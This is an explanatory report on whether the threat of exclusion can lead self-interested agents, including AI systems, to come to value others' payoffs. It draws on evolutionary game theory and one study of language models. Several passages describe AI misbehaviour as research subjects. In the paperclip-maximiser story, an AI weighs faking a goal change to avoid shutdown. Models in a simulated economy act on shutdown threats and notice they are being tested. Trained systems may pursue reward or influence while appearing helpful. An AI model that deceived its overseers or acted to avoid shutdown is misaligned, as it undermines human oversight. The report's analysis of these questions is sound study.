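# Can small value concessions lead self-interested agents to intrinsic cooperation?

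## The claim and the five steps it depends on

Self-interested agents often cooperate. Traders keep their word so that customers return, and firms honour contracts because courts enforce them. Such cooperation lasts about as long as the incentive behind it. Economists, biologists and AI researchers have also asked whether these incentives could change what an agent wants, so that it comes to care about the others it deals with. One version of the idea relies on exclusion, in which an agent loses access to a group's joint gains because the group expels it or its members choose other partners. In this version, a selfish agent facing exclusion gives the others' welfare a small weight in its own goals, then a larger one, and eventually cooperates even when nothing forces it to.

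A thought experiment from the literature on artificial intelligence illustrates the whole process. Programmers build an AI system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It raises itself to roughly human intelligence, and the worried programmers consider shutting it down, which would end its paperclip production. The system could promise to look after them, but it foresees that it would break the promise once it stopped fearing them, and that they probably foresee this too. The risk of being caught faking a change of goals is too high. So it actually rewrites its goals, giving half the weight to paperclips and half to what its programmers want, because it expects to make more paperclips that way. Other people still have reason to fear it, so it rewrites its goals again, giving a third of the weight each to paperclips, the programmers and humanity. By the time it is strong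 enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. Much later it meets thousands of rivals of similar ability. Competition is so harsh that each of them keeps giving up more of its original goal for traits that make the others treat it better, and the system ends up with only a small share of its concern on paperclips.

The story illustrates the claim but is not evidence for it, and the fit is imperfect. The first concession is large, at half of everything the system cares about. Most of the weight it gives up at the end goes to surviving among its rivals, and only a little goes to what those rivals value. An agent can drift far from its original goal without coming to care much about anyone else.

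### Payoffs and the weight on others

An agent's material payoff is what it gains from an interaction in money, resources or offspring, regardless of what it cares about. Its utility describes what it cares about. In *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, Huck and Oechssler (1998) separate the two, with utility guiding an agent's choices and material payoff alone determining its evolutionary success.

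A simple formula connects them:

utility = own material payoff + α × other's material payoff

*Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) traces this form to the economists Helmut Bester and Werner Güth. α is the agent's other-regarding weight. At 0 the agent is selfish, at 1 it values the other's payoff as much as its own, and below 0 it is spiteful and will give up some of its own payoff to make the other worse off. Bester and Güth considered only values from 0 to 1. Later economists let α take any value, so that spite could compete with altruism in the same model.

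In this report, a concession is an increase in α, which is different from a change in behaviour. Suppose a favour lowers the giver's own payoff by 2 and raises the receiver's by 10. If the giver gets nothing in return, doing the favour changes its utility by 10α − 2, so it does the favour only when α is above 0.2. An agent whose α rises from 0 to 0.1 has made a concession but still refuses this favour. It will now do a favour that lowers its own payoff by 0.5 and raises the receiver's by the same 10. A small α therefore leads to few favours beyond those that take little from the giver.

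In the paperclip story, equal weight on paperclips and programmers means α = 1. The later move to thirds leaves α at 1 and adds another party. If an agent gives each of n others a weight of α, the share left for its own goal is 1/(1 + nα), so that share can shrink because the agent cares more about each party or because it cares about more parties. The claim is about caring more about each party. A small first step, such as α = 0.05 towards one other party, would instead have left about 95% of the system's concern on paperclips.

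### Help that nobody will see

Instrumental cooperation lasts only while it serves the agent's other goals, whereas intrinsic cooperation persists when it is unobserved and unrewarded, because the agent values others' payoffs. The two can look identical from outside, but they differ when an agent has a chance to help that nobody will ever see. An instrumental cooperator has no reason to help then, while an intrinsic cooperator will help if what it loses by helping is small enough for its α. Refusing one hidden favour therefore doesn't prove that an agent is selfish if it would have lost a lot by helping.

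Perrault and Wilder (2026) ran something close to this test on language models in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*. Each model acted in a simulated economy where it had to pay 10 credits of upkeep per round and a negative balance meant permanent shutdown. It chose between work packages that earned different amounts for itself and another model. The baseline prompt said the other model would not learn of the choice. In the public version, future partners would see a record of it.

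OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 gave away more when their choices were public, so reputation accounts for part of their generosity. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 valued most other models' credits as highly as its own in the baseline, and this changed little when its choices were public.

The same agent can also have both motives. GPT Sol 5.6 often accepted its own shutdown when this gave 10,000 credits to a model the prompt called its "continuation", but almost never when the prompt called that model a "fork". The descriptions were otherwise identical, so the other model was equally useful in both cases. Perrault and Wilder interpret the difference as a sign that GPT Sol 5.6 has some concern for the other model itself, and that this concern depends on how close the relationship sounds.

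This is decent evidence that the distinction can be measured, but weaker evidence about what these models are like in general. The baseline hid the choice from other models but not from the researchers. Responses from some models mentioned that the scenario might be a test, including 19% of GLM 5.3's baseline responses. Perrault and Wilder also warn that changes in framing can dramatically alter current models' behaviour, so the results may not carry over to other settings.

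Secrecy can remove an agent's incentive to behave well, and so can overwhelming power. In an essay on how to treat agents with different values, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines someone who wakes up in an alien civilisation and is strong enough to kill everyone without consequences. An agent that is "nice" in Carlsmith's sense holds back because it gives the aliens' preferences some weight in their own right. Carlsmith distinguishes this motive from the practical benefits of niceness, which often depend on the parties having comparable power. The paperclip maximiser passes this test when it spares humanity after shutdown is no longer a threat, because a system that had behaved well without giving human preferences any weight of their own would have no such reason to hold back.

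### Five premises

The claim needs all of the following to be true:

1. A small first concession pays. An agent that moves from α = 0 to slightly above it ends up with a higher material payoff than if it had stayed selfish.
2. The group can detect the concession, and treats the agent better because of it.
3. Exclusion makes each larger concession pay as well, so that the pressure does not run out at some low value of α.
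4. Agents do not reverse their concessions when the threat weakens or when they become stronger.
5. The result is intrinsic: the agent at the end of the process would give help that nobody will see.

If each concession makes the next one likely and no agent takes one back, the process is a ratchet. Without that property, concessions might benefit an agent only up to α = 0.3. Exclusion would then produce mildly considerate agents who refuse any favour that requires a large sacrifice. Alternatively, α might rise under threat and fall again afterwards, so the group would have to maintain the threat forever to keep α high.

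Detection is a problem at both the start and the end of the process. If nobody notices a concession, the agent gains nothing from the group but still loses something whenever it does a favour. Groups normally notice conduct, though, and if members judge a newcomer by how much it helps, the newcomer can help more and leave its α at 0. The claim that the resulting cooperation is intrinsic therefore needs its own premise. An agent with a positive α cares about others to some degree by definition, but exclusion may have changed only the agent's conduct and not its α.

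### Three processes that could drive it

The phrase "the agent comes to care" could describe at least three different processes. In selection, each agent's preferences stay fixed, but selfish agents are outcompeted and become rare, so the population's average α rises. In deliberate self-modification, a single agent foresees the consequences of different goals and rewrites its own. Learning or training changes an agent through feedback on its behaviour, without the agent having to plan the change. Evidence for one process does not automatically carry over to another. For example, a model in which altruists outbreed egoists does not imply that an egoist under threat would become an altruist, and an egoist with good reasons to rewrite its goals may be unable to do so.

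The process in the paperclip story is self-modification. The agent has to judge its new goals by its old ones, so it will normally accept the change only if it expects the change to serve the old goals better. In most cases, this requires that how others treat the agent affects how well it achieves those goals, and that others can at least partly see what its goals are. Selection doesn't require this foresight, but it does require variation, many agents and enough time for the successful ones to spread.

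Most of the formal work concerns selection, which economists study with the indirect evolutionary approach. In this approach, an agent inherits a preference type, meaning a utility function such as the formula above with a particular α, rather than a strategy as in standard evolutionary game theory. The agent then chooses whatever its utility function ranks highest, given whom it faces. Both sides' choices determine their material payoffs, and the types that earn more become more common. Alger and Weibull (2018) explain in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* that researchers usually treat behaviour as adapting faster than preferences, so they compare payoffs at an equilibrium, where no agent could raise its own utility by changing only its own choice. They start with a population of one type and add a small share of another. The original type is evolutionarily stable if it earns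 a strictly higher average material payoff than the newcomers whenever the newcomers are rare enough.

The approach grew out of a puzzle about commitment. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, starts with the observation that a blush may give away a lie. Blushing is embarrassing, but being known to blush can be a great advantage where people need trust. In Frank's model, tastes emerge because they help people commit to actions that will later look unattractive. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari gave the idea an influential formal version in 1992. They showed that a preference for reciprocity was evolutionarily stable in a simple two-player game where players knew each other's preferences. Alger and Weibull call both works pioneering, along with earlier ones by Gary Becker and Jack Hirshleifer, and trace the name "indirect evolutionary approach" to a 1998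 paper by Güth and Hartmut Kliemt.

A preference that departs from self-interest need not be kind. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, found an advantage for types with an incentive to harm those who had harmed them. Huck and Oechssler model a game in which a proposer offers a responder either an equal split of a sum of 2 or a tiny amount ε. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. Some responders get satisfaction from rejecting the tiny offer, which costs them ε and the proposer 2 − ε. When groups have fewer than 2/ε members (20, if ε is 0.1), almost every proposer offers the equal split in the long run. Yet no type in the model puts a positive weight on another's payoff. The proposers are fair because they rightly fear rejection, so they would fail the test of unseen help.

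In the same game, unfair offers prevail when Huck and Oechssler let agents inherit fixed strategies instead of preferences. While everyone offers an equal split, responders who would accept anything do as well as those who would reject an unfair offer, so they can become more common. Proposers who make unfair offers can then spread too. When agents inherit preferences, proposers choose afresh as the population changes, so they return to fair offers once enough responders are ready to reject unfair ones. Since the result reverses between these two models of selection, it would be rash to assume that it carries over to learning. Huck and Oechssler say that their approach is meant to explain the preferences people bring into a laboratory, not what they learn there.

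Training is also a kind of selection, but it operates inside one agent. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes an AI system as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence its actions and that gain or lose influence according to the behaviour they cause. If a robot earns reward for picking up trash, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computation made it reach for the trash. But several motives can earn the same reward. A system may want the reward itself, want the influence that comes from doing well in training, or follow a patchwork of habits that happens to score highly. The follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that systems that behave very similarly in training can behave radically differently afterwards, depending on their motives. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out reflection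 and deliberation, which might be the main cause of an AI system's motives.

A system trained under threat of exclusion could therefore become reliably helpful in training with α still at 0. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests one way an instrumental motive might become intrinsic. If a system pursues reward only as a means to some hidden goal and never has occasion to do anything else, it might lose the unused goal and come to want reward for its own sake. But it would then intrinsically value reward, not the welfare of whoever it had been helping.

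## Does a small first concession pay?

Simple arithmetic can largely test the first premise. In a donation game, two agents each decide whether to give up 1 unit so that the other gains 3. If both give, each ends up 2 units ahead. If only one gives, it loses 1 and the other gains 3. If neither gives, nothing changes.

Paying changes an agent's utility by 3α − 1, so the agent pays only if its α is above 1/3. A concession that raises α from 0 to 0.3 doesn't change what the agent does, so it doesn't change its payoff unless the group rewards the higher α itself. Members would then be paying to help an agent that still gives nothing back.

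Crossing the threshold leaves the agent worse off, at least among selfish partners. With α = 0.4 it gives up 1 every time and gets nothing in return, because a selfish partner is better off by 1 if it refuses, whatever the agent does. Two agents with α = 0.4 would earn 2 each, but the first agent to reach 0.4 has no such partner.

### How much concern a game requires

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, generalise this kind of threshold. They add a fraction of everyone's total payoff to each player's own payoff, and define the game's selfishness level as the smallest fraction at which the best outcome for the group becomes an equilibrium. For the donation game above, this level is 1/2. The total includes the player's own payoff, so that payoff counts 1.5 times and the partner's 0.5 times, which is equivalent to α = 1/3.

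The required weight can be much lower in a larger group. If each cooperator gives up 1 and every other member gains 3, Apt and Schäfer's formula translates into α = 1/(3(n − 1)) for a group of n, or about 0.03 in a group of eleven. In their public goods game, the required weight rises with group size because the members share the return. If the group doubles all contributions and splits the result evenly, α has to be 1/3 in a group of four and almost 1/2 in a group of 100. So a small concession can be enough to change behaviour when one act benefits many people in full, but not when they have to divide the same benefit among more people.

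In some games, self-interested agents can sustain the best joint outcome only if they come to care about others' payoffs as much as their own. Apt and Schäfer find an infinite selfishness level for the tragedy of the commons and for Cournot competition, in which rival firms choose how much to produce. This means that no weight α below 1 is enough. A firm that cares about its rivals' profits even slightly less than its own still prefers to produce a little more than would be best for all the firms together.

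These thresholds assume that every player has the same weight. They show what a group of similar agents needs to cooperate, but not whether any one agent would profit from acquiring the weight. In *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, Milchtaich (2012) finds that when all players care more about each other, their total payoff can fall if the equilibrium is unstable (roughly, if players would move away from it after a small disturbance), but not if it is stable.

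### Effort that comes in degrees

Most cooperation is a matter of degree, so suppose each agent chooses an effort x instead of deciding whether to do a single favour. Effort x lowers the agent's own payoff by x² and raises its partner's by 3x. The threshold disappears, and an agent with α = 0.1 now puts in an effort of 0.15. This lowers its own payoff by 0.0225 and raises its partner's by 0.45. But a selfish partner still puts in no effort, so the agent again gets nothing in return.

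What is missing is a link between one agent's effort and how much the other wants to put in. Bester and Güth (1998), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, analyse a game that has one. Two agents choose efforts x and y, and the agent choosing x receives

x(m + k·y − x)

Here m is the basic return on effort, and k determines how the partner's effort changes that return. If k is positive, the efforts are strategic complements, meaning that the harder one agent works, the more the other gains by working harder too. If k is negative, they are strategic substitutes, as when two firms sell in the same market and each firm's output lowers the price the other can get. By assumption, each agent knows the other's weight, so neither has to detect it.

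Call the agent's weight α and its partner's weight β. Each chooses the effort that maximises its own utility given the other's effort, which leads to

x = [m + k(1 + α)y] / 2

y = [m + k(1 + β)x] / 2

The second equation shows how the partner responds. Whenever x rises by one unit, y rises by k(1 + β)/2. An agent that wanted only the highest material payoff, and could count on this response, would choose the effort at which

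m + ky − 2x + kx · k(1 + β)/2 = 0

The last term is what the agent gains because its partner reacts. The agent's actual effort, given its α, satisfies

m + ky − 2x + αky = 0

The two conditions coincide when αy = k(1 + β)x/2. In other words, with the right α, an agent that is simply following its own preferences ends up at the effort that earns it the most. If everyone in the population has the same weight, then x = y and α = β, so α = k(1 + α)/2. Solving for α gives the stable weight:

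α* = k/(2 − k)

With k = 0.5 this is 1/3. The table sets m = 1 and shows what different pairs of agents earn.

| Agent's α | Partner's α | Agent earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.445 | 0.447 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0.446 | 0.465 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.468 | 0.481 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.450 | 0.520 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.510 | 0.429 |

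Here, a small first concession benefits the agent that makes it, even when every other agent is selfish, because selfish partners work harder when paired with an altruist. Alger and Weibull stress that the benefit doesn't come from altruists meeting each other, since a rare altruist in a large population almost never meets another one.

The gain is very small, though. Moving from 0 to 0.05 raises the agent's payoff by about 0.15%, and its partner gains more than four times as much. Evolution can act on differences this small given enough time and a large enough population. An agent considering whether to rewrite its goals might reasonably decide against it, particularly if the change carried any risk.

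Population size also matters because the conceding agent always earns less than its selfish partner. It does well only compared with selfish agents who are paired with each other. If the conceding agent and its partner were the whole population, selection would favour the selfish one.

Once everyone has reached α = 1/3, agents have no incentive to go further. An agent that moves to 1/2 earns 0.468 instead of 0.469, and almost all of the benefit goes to its partner. If everyone valued each other's payoffs as much as their own (α = 1), each would earn 0.500. Moving from 0 to 1/3 raises earnings from 0.444 to 0.469, a bit less than half of the way to 0.500. A population at α = 1 would not stay there without outside pressure, because a selfish newcomer would earn 0.510.

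The weight stops rising at about 0.05 when k = 0.1 and at about 0.82 when k = 0.9. So the more closely the agents' efforts are linked, the less is left to achieve through exclusion.

With substitutes, the same formula gives a negative weight. Bester and Güth did not allow negative weights, so they found self-interest to be stable in this case. Possajennikov (2000), in *On the evolutionary stability of altruistic and spiteful preferences*, allowed them and found that spite is stable. If k = −0.5, for example, two selfish agents earn 0.1600 each. An agent that concedes 0.05 drops to 0.1597 because its partner responds to its restraint by working harder. One that moves to α = −0.2 rises to 0.1607 because its partner works less. Once everyone has moved to −0.2, each earns 0.1563, less than when all were selfish.

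Alger and Weibull show that this pattern holds for a broad class of games in which agents can see each other's weights. Complementary efforts favour altruism, substitutable efforts favour spite, and self-interest is stable if neither agent's effort affects what the other gains from an extra unit of its own. They conjecture that communities which hunted big game might therefore have evolved more altruism than communities which gathered scarce food, where one person's effort leaves less for the next. This illustrates how much depends on the kind of work a group does. A first concession can leave an agent worse off even when its help is very valuable, as in the example where effort x lowers the agent's own payoff by x² and raises its partner's by 3x.

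### Why the first step costs so little

*What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) gives a general explanation. Any change in an agent's goals affects its material payoff directly, through what the agent does, and indirectly, through how others respond. A selfish agent has already chosen the effort that is best for its own payoff, so a slight change in effort barely lowers that payoff, just as a small step away from the top of a smooth hill barely changes one's height. This reasoning does not apply to the indirect effect, which need not be negligible.

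In the game with k = 0.5, an agent with α = 0.05 puts in slightly more effort than is best for itself. If its selfish partner did not react, this would lower the agent's payoff by about 0.00007. The partner's reaction raises the agent's payoff by about 0.00074, roughly ten times as much. Doubling α to 0.1 roughly doubles the gain but quadruples the loss, so the first small increase in α loses the least, and the loss eventually catches up with the gain as α grows.

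Heifetz and colleagues study games with smooth payoffs, choices that vary continuously, and an equilibrium that isn't at the extreme end of what agents can choose. They prove that in almost every such game, and for almost every way of distorting an agent's goals, some amount of distortion benefits the agent. A population in which more successful types spread will therefore not settle on pure self-interest. The donation game doesn't meet the equilibrium condition, even if agents can choose a probability of donating. Selfish agents donate with probability 0, and a slight concern for others isn't enough to change that.

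The theorem also supports cooperation less than it might seem to, because the distortion that benefits an agent can be toward either altruism or spite. Heifetz and colleagues point out that if a little altruism helps an agent, a little spite harms it, and vice versa. Their result therefore undermines the idea that evolution must produce selfish agents, but we can't infer from it whether a given group will reward kindness or aggression.

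It also covers distortions unrelated to concern for others. Heifetz and colleagues apply it to overconfidence, using a game with the same payoffs as Bester and Güth's. Their agents overestimate the return on their own effort and don't care about anyone else. Some overconfidence increases what an agent earns, whether efforts are complements or substitutes. With m = 1 and k = 0.5, the stable amount is an overestimate of about 0.09, and two such agents earn 0.463 each, nearly as much as the 0.469 that two agents with α = 1/3 earn. In both cases, agents benefit because others expect them to work hard, and concern for a partner is only one way to create that expectation.

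A simpler agent, which always puts in an effort of 0.75 regardless of its partner, would also earn 0.469 against a partner with α = 1/3. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton add agents with fixed efforts to Bester and Güth's game and find that concern for others is then no longer the only stable outcome. If agents also lose some payoff for working out a best response to each partner, fixed efforts win in a single game, and the population ends up behaving just as selfish agents would.

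DiGiovanni and colleagues also suggest how the original result could still hold. An agent that plays many different games needs a separate fixed effort for each, but it can use a single α for all of them. In their simulations, agents with other-regarding preferences take over again once the penalty for storing a rule for every game is large enough. I find this a plausible explanation of why a general-purpose agent might have values at all, but the values that evolve can still be spiteful if enough of the games involve substitutes.

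The same reasoning applies to someone who deliberately chooses an agent's goals. Heifetz and colleagues note that, in almost any such game, a player benefits from hiring a delegate whose preferences differ from the player's own. Alger and Weibull describe a well-known 1987 example by Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, in which the owners of two competing firms choose what their managers maximise. Suppose the market price is 7 minus the firms' total output, and each unit costs 2 to make. If both managers maximise profit, each firm earns 2.78. If only one owner tells the manager to give equal weight to profit and sales, that owner's firm earns 3.11, because the rival cuts its output in response. The rival's owner has the same incentive, but if both do this, each firm earns only 2. Foresight therefore doesn't protect agents from the mutual losses that substitutes create.

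### Mutants in a selfish population

Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, return to games with two choices and find that altruists can invade a selfish population there too. They simulate 10,000 agents that all start out selfish (α = 0). In each round the agents pair up at random, see each other's weights and play an equilibrium given their preferences. Agents with higher material payoffs have more offspring. Offspring inherit their parent's weight, except for about one in a thousand, which get a random weight between pure selfishness and caring only about the other agent.

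Salahshour and Couzin vary the reward for mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two defectors get 1 each. When a defector faces a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. They find that cooperation evolves if the reward for mutual cooperation is above 4.

With a reward of 4.1, an agent's behaviour depends on its α as follows:

- Below about 0.22, it always defects.
- Between about 0.22 and 0.25, it prefers to cooperate with a cooperator and to defect against a defector.
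- Above 0.25, it always cooperates.

The narrow middle range lets altruism gain a foothold because the conditional cooperators in it lose nothing against selfish agents and gain when they meet each other. A conditional cooperator defects against selfish agents, so it earns 1 from them, the same as they earn from each other. When two agents from the middle of this range meet, each cooperates about half the time and earns about 2.5 on average.

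Conditional cooperators' success doesn't last. Once selfish agents are rare, unconditional cooperators do slightly better, because conditional cooperators sometimes defect against each other. Selfish agents then return by exploiting the unconditional cooperators, and conditional cooperators recover because they refuse to cooperate with selfish agents. The population keeps cycling between the three types.

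This is good evidence that a selfish population can be vulnerable to altruists, but not that a small first concession benefits the agent who makes it. Successful mutants jump straight to a weight of at least 0.22. An agent that moved to 0.05 would behave exactly like its selfish neighbours and get the same payoff. Salahshour and Couzin report similar results when they introduce mutations in other ways, so a population might drift up to the threshold by chance, but below it selection favours neither higher nor lower weights.

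The result also doesn't extend to the donation game. Cooperation evolves in this model only if the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection add up to more than the payoffs a defector and a cooperator get when they meet. In other words, the game must have strategic complements, meaning that cooperating compares better with defecting when the partner cooperates too. The donation game narrowly fails this condition because both sums are 2. Agents with α below 1/3 always defect and agents above it always cooperate, so there are no conditional cooperators.

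Salahshour and Couzin also study the Stag Hunt, in which cooperation is best for both agents but risky if the partner might not join in. Here the population comes to consist of agents that always cooperate. Always cooperating can take a lot of concern for the partner. Suppose two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and when only one agent defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets 0. Then only agents whose concern α is above 1 cooperate unconditionally.

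In the third game, Snowdrift, the players' efforts are substitutes. Each of two stuck drivers would rather let the other dig, but would dig alone rather than stay stuck. If both dig, they get 4 each. If only one digs, the digger gets 1 and the other gets 5. If neither digs, they get nothing. Weights settle around 1/3, the point at which an agent becomes willing to dig even if its partner digs.

This apparent exception to the rule that substitutes favour spite depends on two modelling choices. First, agents randomise when they could settle on either of two outcomes. When Salahshour and Couzin instead have one driver dig and the other wait, the population evolves to that pattern, and full cooperation disappears. Second, no agent can have a negative weight. A driver with α below −0.2 would never dig, and its partner, knowing this, would dig alone. The spiteful driver would then get 5, while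 the cooperative drivers around it get about 4 from each other.

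## What happens when the group cannot see an agent's values

In the effort game with m = 1 and k = 0.5, concern for others raised an agent's earnings because its partner knew about the concern and worked harder in response. Bester and Güth assumed this knowledge. Suppose instead that agents know what the population is like but can't see any individual's weight. Each agent then chooses the effort that suits a typical partner, so a rare newcomer gets the same treatment as everyone else.

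| Newcomer's α | Everyone else's α | Newcomer earns if visible | Newcomer earns if hidden | Others earn from each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | 0.446 | 0.441 | 0.444 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 0.465 | 0.473 | 0.469 |

Hiding the weights reverses both comparisons. Selfish agents put in an effort of 0.667 with each other, and a newcomer with α = 1/3 puts in more than is best for its own payoff. If its selfish partner knew the newcomer's α, the partner would raise its own effort to 0.682, which would more than make up for the newcomer's loss. A partner that doesn't know stays at 0.667, so nothing offsets the loss. A selfish newcomer among agents with α = 1/3 benefits because they don't know it is selfish, so they keep their effort at 0.75 instead of cutting it to 0.727.

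Spite also loses its advantage. When k = −0.5, a newcomer with α = −0.2 earns 0.1596 among selfish agents who can't see its weight, while they earn 0.1600 from each other. Because its partner doesn't respond to its weight, any departure from self-interest only moves the agent away from the effort that earns it the most.

Even unreliable detection can restore the advantage of a small concession. Suppose a selfish partner discovers the newcomer's weight with some probability and otherwise takes it to be selfish, and the newcomer can tell which has happened. The newcomer comes out ahead if that probability is above about 9% when α = 0.05, or about 63% when α = 1/3. The threshold rises because a hidden weight of α lowers the newcomer's payoff by α²/36, which is tiny at first but grows quickly. So in this example, poor detection limits the size of the concession more than it prevents a first one.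 Heifetz and colleagues also show that self-interest need not prevail when agents observe each other's preferences imperfectly.

### Theorems for hidden and visible preferences

Economists have proved general results for the case where agents can't observe each other's preferences. In 2001, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed that evolution then leads to a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs, in which no agent could earn more by changing only its own choice. Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo found in the same year that self-interest prevails under similar conditions. If a population behaved in any other way, a newcomer could earn more by making a more profitable choice, and the others wouldn't treat it differently because they couldn't see its preferences.

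In 2007, Ely and Yilankaya worked with Eddie Dekel to study every level of visibility in one model. They again found that when preferences are hidden, stable behaviour must be a Nash equilibrium. They also found that every strict Nash equilibrium (one where each agent has a single best choice) is stable in that case. When preferences are fully visible, a population is stable only if its members do as well with each other as two identical agents can.

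Full visibility has this effect because of what biologists and economists call the secret handshake. For example, in an effort game where everyone has α = 1/3, each agent earns 0.469. A newcomer that is indifferent between all outcomes has no preferred effort, so it can copy the residents' effort of 0.75 when it meets them and also earn 0.469. When it meets another of its own type, both put in an effort of 1 and earn 0.500. The newcomer therefore never does worse than the residents and sometimes does better. DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that this argument challenges the stability of the weight Bester and Güth found, which holds only if an α can describe every agent's preferences.

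Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that a strict equilibrium can stop being stable if agents occasionally get a signal that fully reveals the other's preferences, however rare the signal is. In the donation game, for example, an agent can give up 1 unit to provide the other with 3. Suppose a newcomer recognises its own type with probability p and helps only partners it recognises. It earns nothing from selfish agents, who also earn nothing from each other. From its own type it earns 3p on average and gives up p, a gain of 2p, which is positive even if p is 1%. But if the signal is almost uninformative, according to *A note on evolution of preferences*, all strict equilibria remain stable no matter how often agents receive it. For the claim about concessions, this suggests that a group could learn more from occasionally seeing a member's values clearly than from frequent vague hints.

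The theorems rest on different assumptions, which Alger and Weibull (2012) compare in a working-paper version of *Homo Moralis*. Ok and Vega-Redondo study a finite population whose interactions may involve more than two agents. Agents choose from a continuous range, and payoffs have strictly diminishing returns. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya study pairs from an infinitely large population, with a finite list of actions that agents can randomise over. Because such different models lead to the same result about hidden preferences, that result probably doesn't depend on the details of either one.

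This result is about behaviour, though. In the donation game, an agent with a hidden α of 0.2 refuses to give, just as a selfish agent does, so selection does not act against its concern. Such agents could persist or even become common by chance. They would start to give only if a favour took less from them or helped the recipient more, and selection would then act against them.

### Agents that tend to meet their own type

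Both models also assume that agents meet at random. Alger and Weibull (2013) drop this assumption in the published version of *Homo Moralis* and find that hidden preferences can then depart from self-interest. Their index of assortativity, σ, is a resident's chance of meeting a resident minus a newcomer's chance of meeting a resident, when newcomers are very rare. Under random matching σ is 0, because everyone almost always meets residents. If agents only meet their own type, σ is 1.

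The preferences that evolve in their model belong to an agent they call *homo moralis*. If π(x, y) is the material payoff from choosing x when the partner chooses y, its utility is

u(x, y) = (1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x)

The first term is the agent's actual payoff, and the second is the payoff it would get if its partner made the same choice. The weight κ on the second term is the agent's degree of morality. An agent with κ = 0 is selfish, while one with κ = 1 ignores its partner's actual choice and picks whatever would be best if both did it. Alger and Weibull compare the κ = 1 case to Kant's categorical imperative.

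Their main theorem is that the stable degree of morality equals the index of assortativity, κ = σ. A rare newcomer that chooses x while residents choose y meets its own type with probability σ and a resident otherwise, so its average payoff is (1 − σ) · π(x, y) + σ · π(x, x). This is the utility function above with κ = σ. Residents with this weight already make the choice that would earn a newcomer the most, so a newcomer that behaves differently earns less. The proof requires residents to have a single best choice. Alger and Weibull also show that, if there are enough possible types, a population with one settled way of behaving is unstable when that behaviour differs from what *homo moralis* with κ = σ would choose.

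Among siblings who each inherit their preferences from one parent at random, σ is 1/2. In the effort game with k = 0.5, siblings with κ = 1/2 put in 0.8 and earn 0.480 each. A selfish newcomer would earn 0.490 if it only met such agents, but half the time it meets a selfish sibling, which lowers its average to 0.470.

Assortativity doesn't require kinship. In another example from Alger and Weibull, graduates of many business schools form partnerships, half of them between classmates. A teacher at one school changes what a class of 100 learns about ethics and influences 40 of the students. Someone with the new values then has about a 20% chance of a partner who shares them, so σ is about 0.2. In the effort game, this would support earnings of 0.459.

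The stable κ doesn't depend on the game, unlike the stable α with visible preferences. But a given κ may not produce any cooperation. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection, 7 for defecting against a cooperator and 2 for cooperating with a defector, agents always defect if κ is 1/4 or less and always cooperate only if κ is at least 2/3. Selfish agents therefore survive modest assortativity, because agents with the stable κ would also defect.

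Alger and Weibull expect the same person to have a different κ in each kind of interaction, high within the family and close to 0 in an anonymous market. Their model predicts morality within groups and pure selfishness between them when people can tell which group someone belongs to. This counts against the idea that an outsider can win over a group by conceding, since neither side in the model has any moral concern for the other. But the model fixes who meets whom, so it leaves out partner choice and mimicry.

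The weights κ and α are easy to confuse. In the effort game, they lead to the same efforts when they have the same value and everyone shares it, so altruists with α = 1/2 would do as well among siblings as *homo moralis* with κ = 1/2. In other games, the two weights can have very different effects. Alger and Weibull describe a game, suggested to them by Ariel Rubinstein, in which two people each choose one of two options. If they choose differently, the one who picks the first option gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they choose the same option, both get nothing.

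In a country where everyone picks the first option, everyone earns nothing. A visitor with α = 1 would pick the second, giving a local 2. A selfish visitor would do the same to earn 1. A visitor with κ = 1 would choose at random, because that is the best rule for two people who follow the same rule, and the local would get only 1 on average. The locals would therefore prefer the selfish visitor to the one with κ = 1. So evolution with hidden preferences can produce agents that cooperate when nobody is watching, but it selects for a concern with acting on a good general rule, while the claim needs agents that value others' payoffs.

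### Impostors and the cost of complexity

If a group rewards signs of concern, an agent could fake them and stay selfish. Suppose everyone in the effort game has α = 1/3 and an impostor pretends to have α = 1. Its partners raise their effort to 0.8 because they expect it to work hard. It puts in only 0.7 and earns 0.490, while honest agents earn 0.469 with each other. Impostors would then spread until the display was no longer evidence of concern, which leads back to the case of hidden weights. Frank's blush avoids this problem only to the extent that people can't blush, or stop themselves blushing, at will.

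One possible reply to the secret handshake, from DiGiovanni and colleagues, uses complexity costs, which lower an agent's payoff more when its strategy is more complex. Fixed efforts have the lowest complexity cost. A handshake agent has an even higher one than an agent that works out a best response from its α, because it has to behave one way with residents and another with its own type. If everyone starts with the fixed effort that selfish agents would choose, a handshake agent can at best match the residents' payoff when it meets them, before subtracting its higher complexity cost. While it is rare, it mostly meets residents, so it dies out.

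This protection is fairly weak. In the effort game, two handshake agents earn 0.500 from each other, while the residents earn 0.444. If the handshake lowers an agent's payoff by 0.001, handshake agents do better than residents once about 2% of their meetings are with their own type. Even slight assortativity could be enough to reach that share.

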